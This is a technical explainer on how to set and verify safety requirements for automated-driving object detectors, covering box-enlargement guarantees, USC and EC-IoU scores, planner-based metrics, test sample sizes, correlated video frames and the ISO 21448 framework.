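4. Scaling P by k covers G too. P contains I, and it still does after both have grown by the same factor about their own centres. The gap between their edges on any side is the difference between their half-widths minus the offset between their centres. Scaling multiplies the difference by k and leaves the offset unchanged, so the gap cannot shrink. The enlarged P therefore contains the enlarged I, which contains G.

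No smaller factor would work in every case. Suppose a label is 100 pixels wide and the predicted box covers exactly its left half, so the IoU is 0.5. The box extends 25 pixels either side of its centre, but the label's right edge is 75 pixels from that centre, so the box has to triple in width to reach it.

Developers can also start with the largest factor they can accept and calculate the IoU they need:

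IoU = 2 / (1 + k)

For a factor of 1.5, every detection would need an IoU of at least 0.8.

The guarantee is about the label, so it protects a pedestrian only if the label contains the pedestrian. When Cheng and colleagues tried to prove their argument with a computer, they found that it lacked this premise. The guarantee also requires every detection to reach the minimum IoU. The car can't check this for any particular box on the road, because there is no label to compare the box with.

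Testers can measure how often the condition holds. If a detector finds 93% of pedestrians in a test at an IoU threshold of 0.5, enlarging its boxes threefold would cover at least those 93% of labels. The theorem gives no guarantee for the remaining pedestrians, who may have boxes with a lower IoU or no box. Enlarging boxes can't help where the detector drew none, and Schuster and colleagues leave missed objects to future work.

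### The cost in blocked road

The software cannot identify which boxes are too small or on which side, so it enlarges all of them in every direction. In the example of the half-covered label, the enlarged box reaches the right edge but also extends 50 pixels past the left edge, over space that may be free.

Schuster and colleagues compared the proved factors with factors they measured for car widths, using a small YOLOv5 detector and 738 training images from the CARLA driving simulator. The last column of the table applies the proved factor to an accurate box around a car 1.8 metres wide.

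| Minimum IoU | Proved factor | Largest factor measured | Average factor measured | Width of the enlarged box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.26 | 1.08 | 5.4 m |
| 0.6 | 2.33 | 2.00 | 1.07 | 4.2 m |
| 0.7 | 1.86 | 1.59 | 1.06 | 3.3 m |
| 0.8 | 1.50 | 1.44 | 1.04 | 2.7 m |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.02 | 2.2 m |

A factor of 3 would make ordinary driving very difficult. On a road with lanes 3.5 metres wide, the enlarged box around a car in the middle of the next lane would reach 95 cm into the automated car's own lane. An automated car of the same width has only 85 cm to spare on each side, so it could not pass.

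Enlarging the height of the box can be even more disruptive. If the software infers distance from that height, tripling it makes a pedestrian at 50 metres appear to be 17 metres away. The software would then have to get the distance from another source, such as a stereo camera or a laser scanner.

Using a measured factor instead of the proved one would be risky, even though most boxes in the experiment needed almost no enlargement. The largest measured value, 2.26, comes only from images the detector had trained on, and new images could easily contain a worse case. A statistical margin would not have been enough either. At a minimum IoU of 0.5, the average plus six standard deviations is 1.78, which would have left part of at least one car in the training images uncovered.

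A higher minimum IoU reduces the blocked space, but fewer detections reach it. The minimum is especially hard to reach for distant people. With the example camera from the previous section, a pedestrian at 50 metres is 14 pixels wide, and a box that falls 1.4 pixels short on one side has an IoU of only 0.9. Careful annotators may differ by more than 1.4 pixels on where to place that side of the box.

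### Counting the planner's margin

Planning software usually keeps some distance from every box, and this margin can replace part of the enlargement. If the software adds a margin X on each side of an object up to W wide, Schuster and colleagues calculate the remaining factor as:

k − 2X / W, but never less than 1

For cars, the reduction is small. German law allows cars up to 7 metres long and 2.5 metres wide. Such a car can be 7.43 metres across when seen diagonally. With a margin of 50 cm and a minimum IoU of 0.5, the factor falls from 3 to 2.87.

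The result is much better for pedestrians. For a person 50 cm wide, the same formula gives a factor of 1, so the boxes need no enlargement. The difference follows from the second step of the proof, which shows that up to half the object's width can be outside the box at an IoU of 0.5. That is 3.7 metres for the longest car but only 25 cm for the person, which a 50 cm margin covers.

Developers must not count the same margin twice. The error budget in the previous section left only 18 cm of the planning software's clearance for the detector, so the box may miss at most 18 cm of the person's width. For a person 50 cm wide, this requires an IoU of at least 1 − 18/50 = 0.64. For someone in full stride and 90 cm across, it requires at least 0.80.

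Unlike the conventional threshold of 0.5, these thresholds are justified. They also show that a single IoU threshold for all pedestrians is too loose for some or stricter than necessary for others. Limiting the uncovered width directly would avoid this problem.

### Coverage and distance instead of overlap

A box can cover a person in the image and still be in the wrong place on the road. If a detector that works in three dimensions places a large box too far away, the box can hide the whole person from the camera's point of view, yet the car will brake too late. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *USC*, therefore combine two conditions, which they call uncompromising spatial constraints:

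- In the image, the predicted box must contain the whole label.
- Seen from above, the sides of the predicted box that face the car must be no farther away than those of the real object.

Both conditions have yes-or-no answers. To compare detectors, Liao and colleagues also turn them into a score between 0 and 1:

coverage = area of the overlap in the image / area of the label in the image

distance ratio = true distance / the larger of the true and predicted distances

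USC = coverage × average distance ratio

The average is a geometric mean over the box's nearest, leftmost and rightmost corners, as seen from the car. Developers should take the formula from this paper, because the version in the group's later paper, *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), has a maximum where there should be a minimum. As printed, that version would give a full score to boxes that are too far away.

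Suppose a stationary car 4 metres long is straight ahead, with its rear bumper 10 metres away. Two detectors get its size right, but one places it a metre too far away and the other a metre too near. Seen from above, each box overlaps the label by 3 metres out of a combined 5, so both have an IoU of 0.6. But the near box meets both USC conditions and scores 1, while the far box scores about 0.75. The far box looks smaller in the image, which lowers its coverage to 0.83, and its distance ratio is 0.91.

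The near box can cause unnecessary braking, and USC does not penalise that. Any box that is large enough and near enough scores 1, even if it fills the road. Liao and colleagues deal with this by averaging USC with the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), the standard score of a public driving dataset called nuScenes. Half of NDS is mean average precision, and the other half depends on errors in position, size, orientation, speed and attributes such as whether a car is parked. They call the combined score NDS-USC:

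NDS-USC = (NDS + average USC over all classes) / 2

Mean average precision is the main part of NDS-USC that reflects missed objects, and it accounts for only a quarter of the score. A detector can therefore offset a ten-point loss in mean average precision with a five-point gain in USC. USC applies only to objects the detector found. A requirement based on NDS-USC would still need a separate limit on misses.

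### Giving the near side more weight

The other measure from the same group, ego-centric intersection over union (EC-IoU), changes how much each part of an object counts. Seen from above, every point of the label receives a weight:

weight = (distance to the centre of the label / distance to the point)^α

Points closer to the car than the label's centre have weights above 1, and points behind the centre have weights below 1. Developers choose α, and a larger value increases the difference. The score is then:

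EC-IoU = weighted area of the overlap / (weighted area of the label + area of the predicted box outside the label)

In the example of the car 10 metres ahead, α = 2 gives an EC-IoU of about 0.65 for the near box and 0.55 for the far one. As with ordinary IoU, only a perfect match scores 1, so an oversized box scores less than 1. EC-IoU is therefore useful for training, because it distinguishes between boxes that all score 1 on USC.

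EC-IoU can't serve as a safety criterion on its own. If the predicted box misses only the nearest 40 cm of the car ahead, EC-IoU is still about 0.87. The weights also become nearly equal as the distance grows. For a pedestrian 50 metres away, they range from 0.98 to 1.02 even with α = 4, so EC-IoU is practically the same as IoU at the distance that matters in the crossing study.

For large objects nearby, the weighting can reveal errors that IoU does not show. *EC-IoU* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested four detectors on nuScenes. For one laser-based detector, the average IoU was 0.74 for both cars and trucks, but the average EC-IoU was 0.73 for cars and 0.61 for trucks. For the other three detectors, the drop from IoU to EC-IoU was also much larger for trucks than for cars. The predicted boxes apparently tended to miss the near side of trucks, which is the side a car would hit.

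The 2026 paper found a similar error in detectors that combine a car's sensors with cameras and laser scanners at an intersection. For the laser-based version, mean average precision from the car's viewpoint fell from 67.5% to 55.8% when EC-IoU replaced IoU to decide which detections were correct. The score for the car's own scanner alone fell much less, from 57.0% to 55.1%. The roadside sensors helped the car find more objects but also tended to place the boxes slightly too far away, so the stricter score reduced their advantage from 10.5 percentage points to 0.7.

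### Which detectors look better?

The new scores matter mainly because they rank some detectors differently from the old ones. In their 2026 paper, Liao and colleagues compared nine detectors on nuScenes: four that use cameras, four that use laser scanners and one that uses both. The camera-based PGD and the combined detector, BEVFusion, did well on the standard measures but were weaker on USC. Camera-based detectors as a group scored closer to the others on USC than on the standard measures, because USC tolerates boxes that are too large or too near.

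An earlier comparison of four detectors shows the same effect at close range. Within 10 metres, PGD scored higher than FCOS3D, an older camera-based detector, on NDS and mean average precision, but lower on USC. A developer choosing between them by the standard scores would have picked the one that covered nearby objects less well.

These comparisons show that the choice of score can change which detector is chosen. Finding out which choice leads to fewer collisions requires testing the detectors in a vehicle or a simulator.

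### Do the scores predict collisions?

Liao and colleagues did this for their 2022 paper. In the simulation, an automated car drives from a drop-off zone to a parking space, and a pedestrian crosses in front of it. The car brakes fully whenever it detects an object within its braking range. The researchers varied the pedestrian, the walking speed, the timing and the lighting, and ran 100 simulations for each of twelve detectors.

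They then calculated how closely each score followed the collision rate across the twelve detectors. A correlation of 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a straight line, and 0 that there is no linear relationship. The result was 0.699 for mean average precision, 0.806 for NDS, 0.814 for average USC and 0.925 for NDS-USC. (Better scores went with fewer collisions, so the correlations are actually negative, but the paper gives them without the sign.)

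With only twelve detectors, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.75 to 0.98 for NDS-USC and 0.21 to 0.91 for mean average precision. Ten of the detectors were retrained versions of PGD, so the experiment mainly compares variants of one network in one parking task. It supports the claim that coverage matters, but it is weak evidence that NDS-USC is the best of the four scores.

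Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested a wider range of detectors. They put 16 of them into a complete self-driving system and drove it through simulated city traffic. They too found that NDS followed driving performance more closely than average precision did. They did not test USC, so the only evidence that NDS-USC is better than NDS comes from the parking simulation.

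### Training a driving model on the near side

More recent evidence comes from changing how a detector is trained and observing the effect on driving. SparseDrive is an end-to-end driving model, so developers train its object detection and path planning together. In their 2026 paper, Liao and colleagues added EC-IoU to its detection training and changed nothing else. The share of planned paths that led to a collision fell from 0.111% to 0.086% with α = 2, and to 0.078% with α = 4, a reduction of nearly 30%. Each figure is an average over ten training runs.

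This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed one thing and measured the result. It also supports the criticism of standard scores, because the version with the fewest collisions had the lowest NDS of the three (51.5%, compared with 52.4% for the original). A developer who selected by NDS would have chosen the version with the most collisions.

However, the nuScenes validation set has about 6,000 frames, so the two rates correspond to only about seven and five frames. Repeating the training ten times averages out chance differences between training runs, but it does not add new traffic situations. The frames are also recordings, so the car never follows the planned path and nobody on the road reacts to it.

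The benefit may not extend to pedestrians. Liao and colleagues (2024) retrained PGD with EC-IoU. With EC-IoU as the matching rule, its average precision rose from 14.5% to 18.5% for cars but fell from 5.6% to 5.3% for pedestrians. Liao and colleagues suspect this is because pedestrians are too small, too few in the training data and too rarely close to the car. A developer who wants to protect pedestrians would have to check pedestrian results separately.

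### Scoring the plan or the object

Some researchers skip the geometry of the box and ask whether an error would change what the car does. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) introduced the best-known score of this kind, planning KL-divergence (PKL). It uses a neural network that has learned from recorded drives to predict where a car will go next, given the objects around it. Testers run this network twice, once with the labelled objects and once with the detector's output. Each run gives a probability distribution over the car's future positions, and PKL adds up the differences between the two distributions over the next few seconds:

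PKL = sum over future times of D(positions given the labels, positions given the detections)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A perfect detector scores 0. If a detector misses a parked car behind a wall, the predicted path hardly changes, so the miss barely raises the score.

PKL can therefore differ between situations that get similar standard scores. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) found that one detector had a PKL of 0.13 when the car was stationary and 1.35 when it was moving slowly, although its mean average precision was about the same (0.49 and 0.51).

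The weakness of the approach is that the result depends on the planning network. According to the same paper, this network doesn't have the car's route, so at an intersection it can't determine whether the car is about to turn left or right. A large difference between plans also doesn't necessarily indicate danger, since it can come from stopping too early as well as from swerving towards a pedestrian.

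*Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) reports serious detection errors that PKL missed, and proposes another planner-based score. Schreier and colleagues also warn against relying only on such scores. For a safety case, the test should at least use the same planning software as the vehicle, and developers would have to repeat the evaluation whenever they change that software.

Other scores weigh objects by how dangerous it would be to miss them. In *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2020) predict the movement of every object for slightly longer than the car needs to brake. If the detector has missed an object that comes closer than a calculated safe distance, they estimate the speed of a possible impact and multiply the score by a penalty factor. The factor is 0.9 if a collision would have almost no effect,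 0.75 for a risk of minor injuries, 0.5 for serious injuries and 0 for a probable death.

In one example, a detector finds five of nine objects and reports no false ones, so its precision is 100%. One of the missed objects is a cyclist in the car's path, and the safety score is 0. In a simulated rural scene, a detector with a recall of only 0.14 has a safety score of 0.79, because it mostly missed a distant object that was no danger to the car.

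Volk and colleagues also attach verdicts to ranges of scores. A score between 0.4 and 0.6, for instance, is "good", with a low probability of minor injuries. They chose these ranges, like the penalty factors, by judgement and did not compare them with collision rates. The verdicts therefore can't serve as acceptance criteria in a safety case without further evidence.

A simpler approach is to count misses of nearby objects separately. In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Feifel, Franke and colleagues calculate that a car travelling at 30 km/h needs 22 metres for an emergency stop. They report a separate miss rate for clearly visible pedestrians within that distance. They trained four types of detector eleven times each. The type with the worst average miss rate on the standard benchmark, 11.6%, came second for nearby pedestrians, with 4.5%. Another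 type came first on both measures. The confidence intervals of most types overlap at close range, so their exact order is uncertain.

Separate counts are easier to defend than a weighted total, because each has a clear meaning and an assessor can recalculate the 22 metres. However, Feifel and colleagues count a pedestrian as found if the IoU is above 0.5, so a detection of a nearby person can pass the test even if the box leaves out an arm or a leg.

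### Can a correlation set a pass mark?

Suppose a developer finds that NDS-USC has a correlation of 0.925 with the collision rate and proposes to accept any detector that scores at least 70%. The correlation does not justify that threshold, because it only describes how well the score sorts detectors from better to worse. It would be the same if every detector in the experiment had caused ten times as many collisions, so all of them could be unacceptable.

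To set a pass mark, the developer would need the actual collision rates, a curve that relates them to the scores, and an acceptance criterion for the whole vehicle. Liao and colleagues give the correlations but not the collision rates. In the 2022 paper, they leave a deployment threshold to future work.

Even a well-measured curve would only roughly predict a single detector's collision rate. With a correlation of 0.925, the typical prediction error is 38% of the standard deviation in collision rates between detectors. If that standard deviation were 10 percentage points, the prediction would typically be off by about 4 points. A new detector could also fail in ways that none of the twelve did, and the curve would not reflect that.

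The 2026 paper contains an example of how a correlation can mislead when it leaves its original setting. Liao and colleagues estimate how many collisions roadside sensors could prevent at an intersection. They assume 5.48 collisions a year without the sensors and a correlation of −0.8, which they base on the parking simulation. They then convert an improvement of 7.5 points in detection into collisions:

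change in collisions = −0.8 × (2.34 / 5) × 7.5 = −2.81 a year

Here 5 is a typical spread in detection scores, and 2.34 is the square root of 5.48. This would cut collisions by 51%. They acknowledge that the estimate rests on strong assumptions, but the calculation has a more basic flaw. The 2.34 measures how much the number of collisions varies by chance from year to year, but the formula requires how much that number varies between detectors.

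As a result, the answer depends on the unit of time. Over ten years, the same intersection would have 54.8 collisions. The square root of that is 7.4, so the formula would give a reduction of 8.9, or only 16%, from the same sensors. For an intersection with one collision a year, the formula predicts fewer than zero collisions.

Research on complete driving models gives another reason for caution. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) found that a common measure of error on recorded data was only very weakly correlated with how well the models drove. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) used more simulated towns and more measures of driving quality than earlier work, and found even weaker correlations. A relationship that looks strong in one set of scenarios may not hold in a larger one.

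Correlations are still useful for choosing what to measure and which of several detectors to test further, but the pass mark has to come from the hazard. For the pedestrian at the kerb, the error budget left 18 cm, so the requirement could be that once the car reaches its braking distance, no more than 18 cm of a person's width on the side nearest the road may be outside the box. Developers would also need to limit how much nearer or farther than the real person the box may be, limit how often an approach may break either rule, and count missed pedestrians as failures.

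## How much test evidence shows that a requirement is met?

A detector can pass a small test by luck. Suppose a requirement allows a detector to miss the pedestrian in fewer than 1% of encounters, and testers record 100 separate encounters without a miss. A detector that misses the pedestrian in 1% of encounters would do equally well 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37), so the result is weak evidence that the detector meets the requirement.

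### Testing without a failure

If each trial is independent and fails with probability α, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − α)ⁿ. Testers choose δ, the risk they accept of passing a detector whose failure rate is at the limit, and solve for n:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

Showing that a failure rate is below 1% with 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) requires 299 trials without a failure. The aircraft alert, which may miss 2 signs in 10,000, requires about 15,000 such trials, or 7,500 flights if the aircraft meets two signs per flight. At 95% confidence, the number of trials is approximately 3 / α, where α is the maximum allowed failure rate. This approximation is known as the rule of three.

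These are minimum numbers. If the alert fails once during the test, the testers need about 23,700 encounters instead of 15,000. A detector also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One that misses 1 sign in 10,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 15,000 encounters without a miss. A detector that misses signs at a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74% chance.

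### Pai's 26,393 images

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai calculates a sample size for the limit on misses per image instead. The calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over independent samples is likely to be from the true average:

n ≥ ln(2 / δ) / (2ε²)

Here ε is the error the testers can tolerate in the measured miss rate. Pai requires a miss rate of 0.1 but calculates that 0.124 would still meet the safety objective, and sets ε at half the difference, 0.012. With δ = 0.001, the formula gives 26,393 images. If a detector misses the sign in a fraction 0.1 of them, its true miss rate is very unlikely to be above 0.112.

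Pai chose δ to match the order of magnitude of the safety objective, but the objective limits how often an alert fails in service, while δ limits how often a test gives a misleading result. Pai also acknowledges that Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic and suggests the normal approximation to the binomial as an alternative. That approximation would need about 6,800 images for the same tolerance and confidence.

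The larger problem is that the test measures the wrong rate. The test would pass the detector described earlier, which finds a sign either in every image or in none. The test also saves little effort. If the images must be independent, the testers can safely take only one from each approach to a sign, so they need 26,393 approaches. They could test the limit per encounter directly, at the same 99.9% confidence, with about 34,500 approaches without a failure.

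### Why neighbouring frames are not separate trials

Successive video frames show the same objects from nearly the same position, but whether errors repeat depends on their cause. Salay and colleagues give the example of a detector that misjudges the position of an oncoming car. They treat each error caused by rain as independent, whereas an error caused by the car's reflective surface will recur in every frame.

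A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much evidence remains:

effective sample size = number of frames / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here m is the number of frames per recording and ρ is the correlation between results in the same recording. The nuScenes validation set has 6,019 frames from 150 recordings, or about 40 frames each. Those frames provide as much evidence as about 1,200 independent frames if the correlation is 0.1, about 290 if it is 0.5, and only 150 if every frame in a recording gives the same result.

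If testers divide frames at random, frames from the same recording can end up in both the data used to tune the detector and the data used to test it. Testers can avoid this problem by putting all frames from a recording in the same set.

### A performance target with a guarantee

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, show how much the choice between frames and recordings matters. They tested car detectors on laser-scanner data from nuScenes and KITTI. Each detector combines four neural networks with the same design (PointPillars) but different random starting values, and reports a car only if at least three draw a matching box.

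The detector then rejects any car detection whose uncertainty is above a threshold, so the planning software never receives it. Patel and Jung use one of two measures of uncertainty. The position measure rises as the networks' boxes overlap less, and the existence measure rises as the networks' confidence falls.

Their performance target limits the share of accepted detections that are wrong, calculated for each frame and averaged over all frames. A detection is wrong if it does not match a labelled car with an IoU of at least 0.5, so badly placed boxes count as wrong, as do false alarms. They set limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% in advance, and added 5% and 10% for exploration. They leave the vehicle manufacturer to derive a limit from the risk allocated to the detector.

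To choose the threshold, they use a published procedure called Learn then Test:

1. List the candidate thresholds in advance, from strictest to most lenient.
2. For each candidate, calculate how probable a result at least as good as the measured one would be if the true share of wrong detections were above the limit.
3. Accept candidates in order while this probability is at most 5%, and stop at the first that fails.
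4. Use the last candidate accepted.

If testing stops at the first candidate threshold that fails, the risk of choosing one that breaks the limit stays at 5%, however many candidates are on the list. This guarantee requires independent samples and covers only conditions like those in the data used to choose the threshold.

Patel and Jung therefore test the same threshold in a different condition, such as rain. They calculate a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong detections there and compare it with the limit. With a limit of 1%, for example:

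- An interval of 0.2% to 0.8% makes the target "applicable", because the data show that the detector meets it.
- An interval of 1.5% to 3% makes it "not applicable", because the data show that the detector exceeds the limit.
- An interval of 0.5% to 2% leaves the result "not determined".

Patel and Jung advise developers to treat a condition with an undetermined result as unverified and to record more data.

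### What happened at long range and in rain

They compared near with far cars, clear weather with rain, and KITTI with nuScenes. Far meant beyond about 35 metres in KITTI and 21 metres in nuScenes. They trained a separate detector on each dataset, so the comparison between datasets also changes the detector and therefore serves as a control. They repeated every test with five random divisions of the data. The table gives the results of counting each frame as an independent trial.

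| Threshold moved | Result at the 1% limit | Result at the exploratory 10% limit |
|---|---|---|
| From near to far | Not applicable in one of five divisions on KITTI, with the position measure | Not applicable in at least four of five divisions, with at least one measure |
| From far to near | Not applicable in three of five divisions on nuScenes, with the existence measure | Applicable in all five |
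| From clear weather to rain | Never "not applicable" | Not applicable in at least four of five divisions, with at least one measure |
| From nuScenes to KITTI | Not applicable in all five divisions, with the position measure | Not applicable in all five, with the position measure |

Wrong detections became far more common at long range, rising on KITTI from 34% to 76% of all detections before any were rejected. The position measure also became worse at separating correct from wrong detections. Its AUROC, a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, fell from 0.915 to 0.845.

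In rain, the AUROC of the existence measure rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856, even though the share of wrong detections among those accepted rose from 9% to 17% at a threshold chosen for the 10% limit. AUROC depends on how well the measure ranks detections, not on how many of them are wrong. It also rose in the move from nuScenes to KITTI, from 0.749 to 0.905. But uncertainty values were generally lower on KITTI, so the same threshold accepted about 25% of the wrong detections, up from 8% on nuScenes.

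Where results met the 1% limit, the transferred thresholds kept at most 29% of the correct detections, and in one case almost none. A frame with no accepted detections counts as having no wrong ones, so a detector can meet this target by rejecting everything. On nuScenes, the detector had found only 40% of the labelled cars to begin with, so keeping 29% of those would leave the planning software with about 12%. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target, a minimum share of labelled cars that must reach the planning software.

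### The same results counted by recording

When Patel and Jung counted frames, 168 of 240 tests ended with a clear result, either "applicable" or "not applicable". When they counted each recording as one trial, only 5 did. All five were "applicable" results on nuScenes at the exploratory 10% limit.

The table uses the zero-failure formula to give the minimum number of independent trials for each limit, assuming that none contains a wrong detection. Testing takes more trials than selection because the test allows an error probability of only 2.5% in each direction.

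| Limit | Trials to select a threshold | Trials to test it | Enough frames in every condition? | Enough recordings for near and far cars on nuScenes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 | Yes | Yes |
| 5% | 59 | 72 | Yes | No |
| 1% | 299 | 368 | Yes | No |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 | No | No |

Patel and Jung set aside some of the 150 nuScenes recordings to fix the candidate thresholds, which left 68 for selection and 67 for testing. Only 24 of the 150 showed rain in daylight. KITTI had only 45 recordings, too few for any of the limits. When evidence is counted in recordings, neither dataset could show that a detector met even the 1% target.

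The failures that Patel and Jung found by counting frames are still a useful warning. They reappeared in most divisions of the data when whole recordings were kept together but frames were still counted. However, the 95% confidence does not hold for dependent frames. The rainy recordings also differed from the clear ones in location and traffic, so rain may not be the only cause. Some detections counted as wrong may have been real cars that annotators had not labelled. The figures also describe only one detector design, which was trained on nuScenes for about half the usual time.

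A developer can use the formula to plan data collection. Selecting and testing a threshold for rain at the 1% limit would take at least 667 independent recordings. At 20 seconds each, they total less than four hours of driving, but they can't all come from one rainy afternoon because they would not be independent. The nuScenes recordings are not fully independent either, because some come from the same continuous drive.

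Covering more conditions also requires more data for each one. If a safety case relies on ten selected thresholds and allows a total error risk of 5%, each selection may have a risk of only 0.5%. At the 1% limit, the minimum number of recordings for each selection rises from 299 to 528.

### How an average hides a weak condition

A detector can meet a failure-rate limit on average but exceed it in rain, because most of the test data comes from clear weather. *CUBICS* (2026) estimates a detector's performance separately for each driving situation. It found local weaknesses and gaps in the data that a single overall failure rate had hidden.

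Salay and colleagues split the error rate by condition and add the parts together:

P(dangerous misses) = sum over conditions of P(dangerous misses in the condition) × P(condition)

They apply this to a laser-based detector in a car braking for a stopped vehicle. Braking takes up to 55 frames, and missing the vehicle in 14 or more of them could lead to a crash. They separate crowded scenes, which have more than ten objects within 40 metres, from all others. To allow for limited data, they use the upper end of a 99% confidence interval for the miss rate in each type of scene and for how often that type occurs.

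| | Uncrowded scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all frames, upper limit | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Test frames with a car ahead | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Miss rate, upper limit | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of 14 or more misses | 1.15 in 100,000 | 206 in 100,000 |
| Contribution to the total | 1.1 in 100,000 | 8.9 in 100,000 |

Crowded scenes account for 89% of the total, although the detector missed a slightly smaller share of cars in them than in other scenes. Their share is this large because the researchers had only 67 crowded frames, so the true miss rate in crowds could be much higher than the measured 4.5%. If they had tested 1,479 crowded frames and measured the same rate, the total would have fallen from 10 in 100,000 to about 1.1 in 100,000. Using a single miss rate for all frames would have given a total of about 1 in 100,000 and hidden the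 lack of evidence about crowds.

The calculation still understates the uncertainty. Salay and colleagues use a normal approximation, which they consider suitable for more than 30 samples, but a miss rate of 4.5% in 67 frames means only three misses. An exact binomial interval has an upper limit of about 15%, compared with 11% from the approximation. Because the calculation requires 14 misses, the higher limit raises the total to about 160 in 100,000, 16 times the published figure. The calculation also assumes that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues accept that this assumption fails for unusual cars, which the detector may miss in every frame, and propose a separate formula for them.

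To get enough data on a rare condition, developers can record it more often than it occurs on the road. They then have to weight the results by each condition's real frequency, because a plain average would give the rare condition too much influence. Dong and colleagues distinguish tests designed to find as many failures as possible from tests designed to estimate how often failures will occur in use. A set of deliberately difficult images helps find faults, but its failure rate does not estimate the rate on the road.

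Testing the limit in every condition makes weights unnecessary. If the share of wrong detections is below 1% in both clear weather and rain, it is below 1% for any mixture of the two. This works only if each frame belongs to one condition and the test frames represent that condition well. It does not work for near and far cars, which can appear in the same frame.

### How far can the evidence itself be trusted?

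A confidence interval covers only the uncertainty from a limited sample. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), by Simon Burton and Benjamin Herd, distinguishes this uncertainty from doubts about whether the evidence is valid. A team may measure a failure rate precisely but be unable to show that its samples are independent or that the measured property is closely related to safety. Collecting more of the same data would narrow the interval without resolving either doubt. Burton and colleagues also warn that a test set is likely to share the biases of the training data.

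Burton and Herd use the term "assurance uncertainty" for the unknown difference between the estimated failure rate and the actual rate in operation. To deal with it, developers need qualitative arguments alongside the numbers, such as reasons to believe that the test routes represent the intended roads.

In *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, Herd and Burton (2024) try to quantify some of these doubts. Their example is a network that recognises construction signs so that a car on a motorway can hand control back to the driver. It recognised 470 of 480 signs in the test images, a recall of 98%.

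They use subjective logic, a method that divides the evidence for a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. They assign two units of evidence to uncertainty, so it shrinks as the sample grows:

- Belief: 470 / 482 = 0.975
- Disbelief: 10 / 482 = 0.021
- Uncertainty: 2 / 482 = 0.004

These values give a probability distribution for the true recall, with an interval from 95.6% to 99.1%. Herd and Burton call this a 95% interval, but it matches a 99% interval. A 95% interval would run from about 96.1% to 98.8%. With either interval, the 480 images could support a requirement of 95%, but not one of 98%. The calculation also treats every image as independent, so the interval would have to be wider if several images showed the same physical sign.

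Next, they reduce the belief to allow for errors in the network's calibration, meaning how well its confidence scores match its actual success rate. This lowers the bottom of the interval to 94%, the value they recommend for a safety assessment. However, their formula gives 0.004 for the uncertainty about calibration, but they use 0.0002. Correcting this error lowers the bottom of the interval to about 93%.

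This step may not belong in the calculation. Poor calibration can lead to missed signs, but the recall of 470 out of 480 already includes those misses. Herd and Burton acknowledge that further experiments are needed to show how well their distributions reflect the real statistical uncertainty. A follow-up paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* (2024), uses subjective logic to judge whether a detector or other learned function meets a numerical requirement.

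Finally, they consider how much of the ODD the test data cover. Developers can list combinations of conditions, such as a wet road in the evening without fog, and count how many appear in the data. Herd and Burton had no measured coverage, so they tried several values. The bottom of the interval fell to 91% with 99% of the combinations covered, and to 70% with 90% covered. The exact results depend on how they combined the evidence, but even small gaps in the data can lower the result substantially when the measurement itself is precise. The calculation also includes only the combinations on the list. If nobody had listed heavy smoke, the condition that led to Zoox's recall in 2026, its absence from the test data would not have lowered the result.

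## What do road-vehicle standards and regulators ask for?

ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are the two international standards most directly relevant to a car's object detector. They describe how developers should arrive at minimums for recall, IoU or box size, and what developers must do if the detector meets a requirement only in some conditions, but they set no minimums themselves. Regulators set numbers for the whole vehicle, and either test the finished vehicle on a track or examine the manufacturer's safety case.

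### From acceptable risk to a detector target

Carmakers have long used ISO 26262, which deals with faults such as a broken sensor or a software bug. A detector that misses a pedestrian in low sun may have no such fault, because it works exactly as built. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards from such performance limits, a subject known as the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF).

Patel and Jung summarise the terms that matter to someone who sets a detector target:

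- An acceptance criterion represents the absence of an unreasonable level of risk. It applies to the whole vehicle.
- A validation target is a value that developers use to argue that the vehicle meets the acceptance criterion.
- A triggering condition, such as rain, can set off hazardous behaviour, and developers must evaluate how the system responds to it.

If a manufacturer decides that its car may hit at most one pedestrian per 10 million kilometres, then by the rule of three a suitable validation target would be 30 million kilometres of representative driving without such a collision. Developers still need a derivation like Pai's to work out from these numbers what recall the detector needs. ISO 21448 mentions performance targets for components but, according to Patel and Jung, does not define the term.

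The standard also lets developers choose the principle behind the acceptance criterion. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, list four:

- The new system is at least as good overall as the one it replaces.
- Its benefits outweigh the risks it adds.
- The risk is as low as reasonably practicable.
- The added risk is small compared with people's lowest natural risk of death.

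The choice of principle can change the result. A car that hit more pedestrians than human drivers do, but saved a larger number of its own passengers, could satisfy the second principle and still fail the first if the manufacturer applied the first to pedestrians separately. A safety case therefore has to justify the choice of principle as well as the number.

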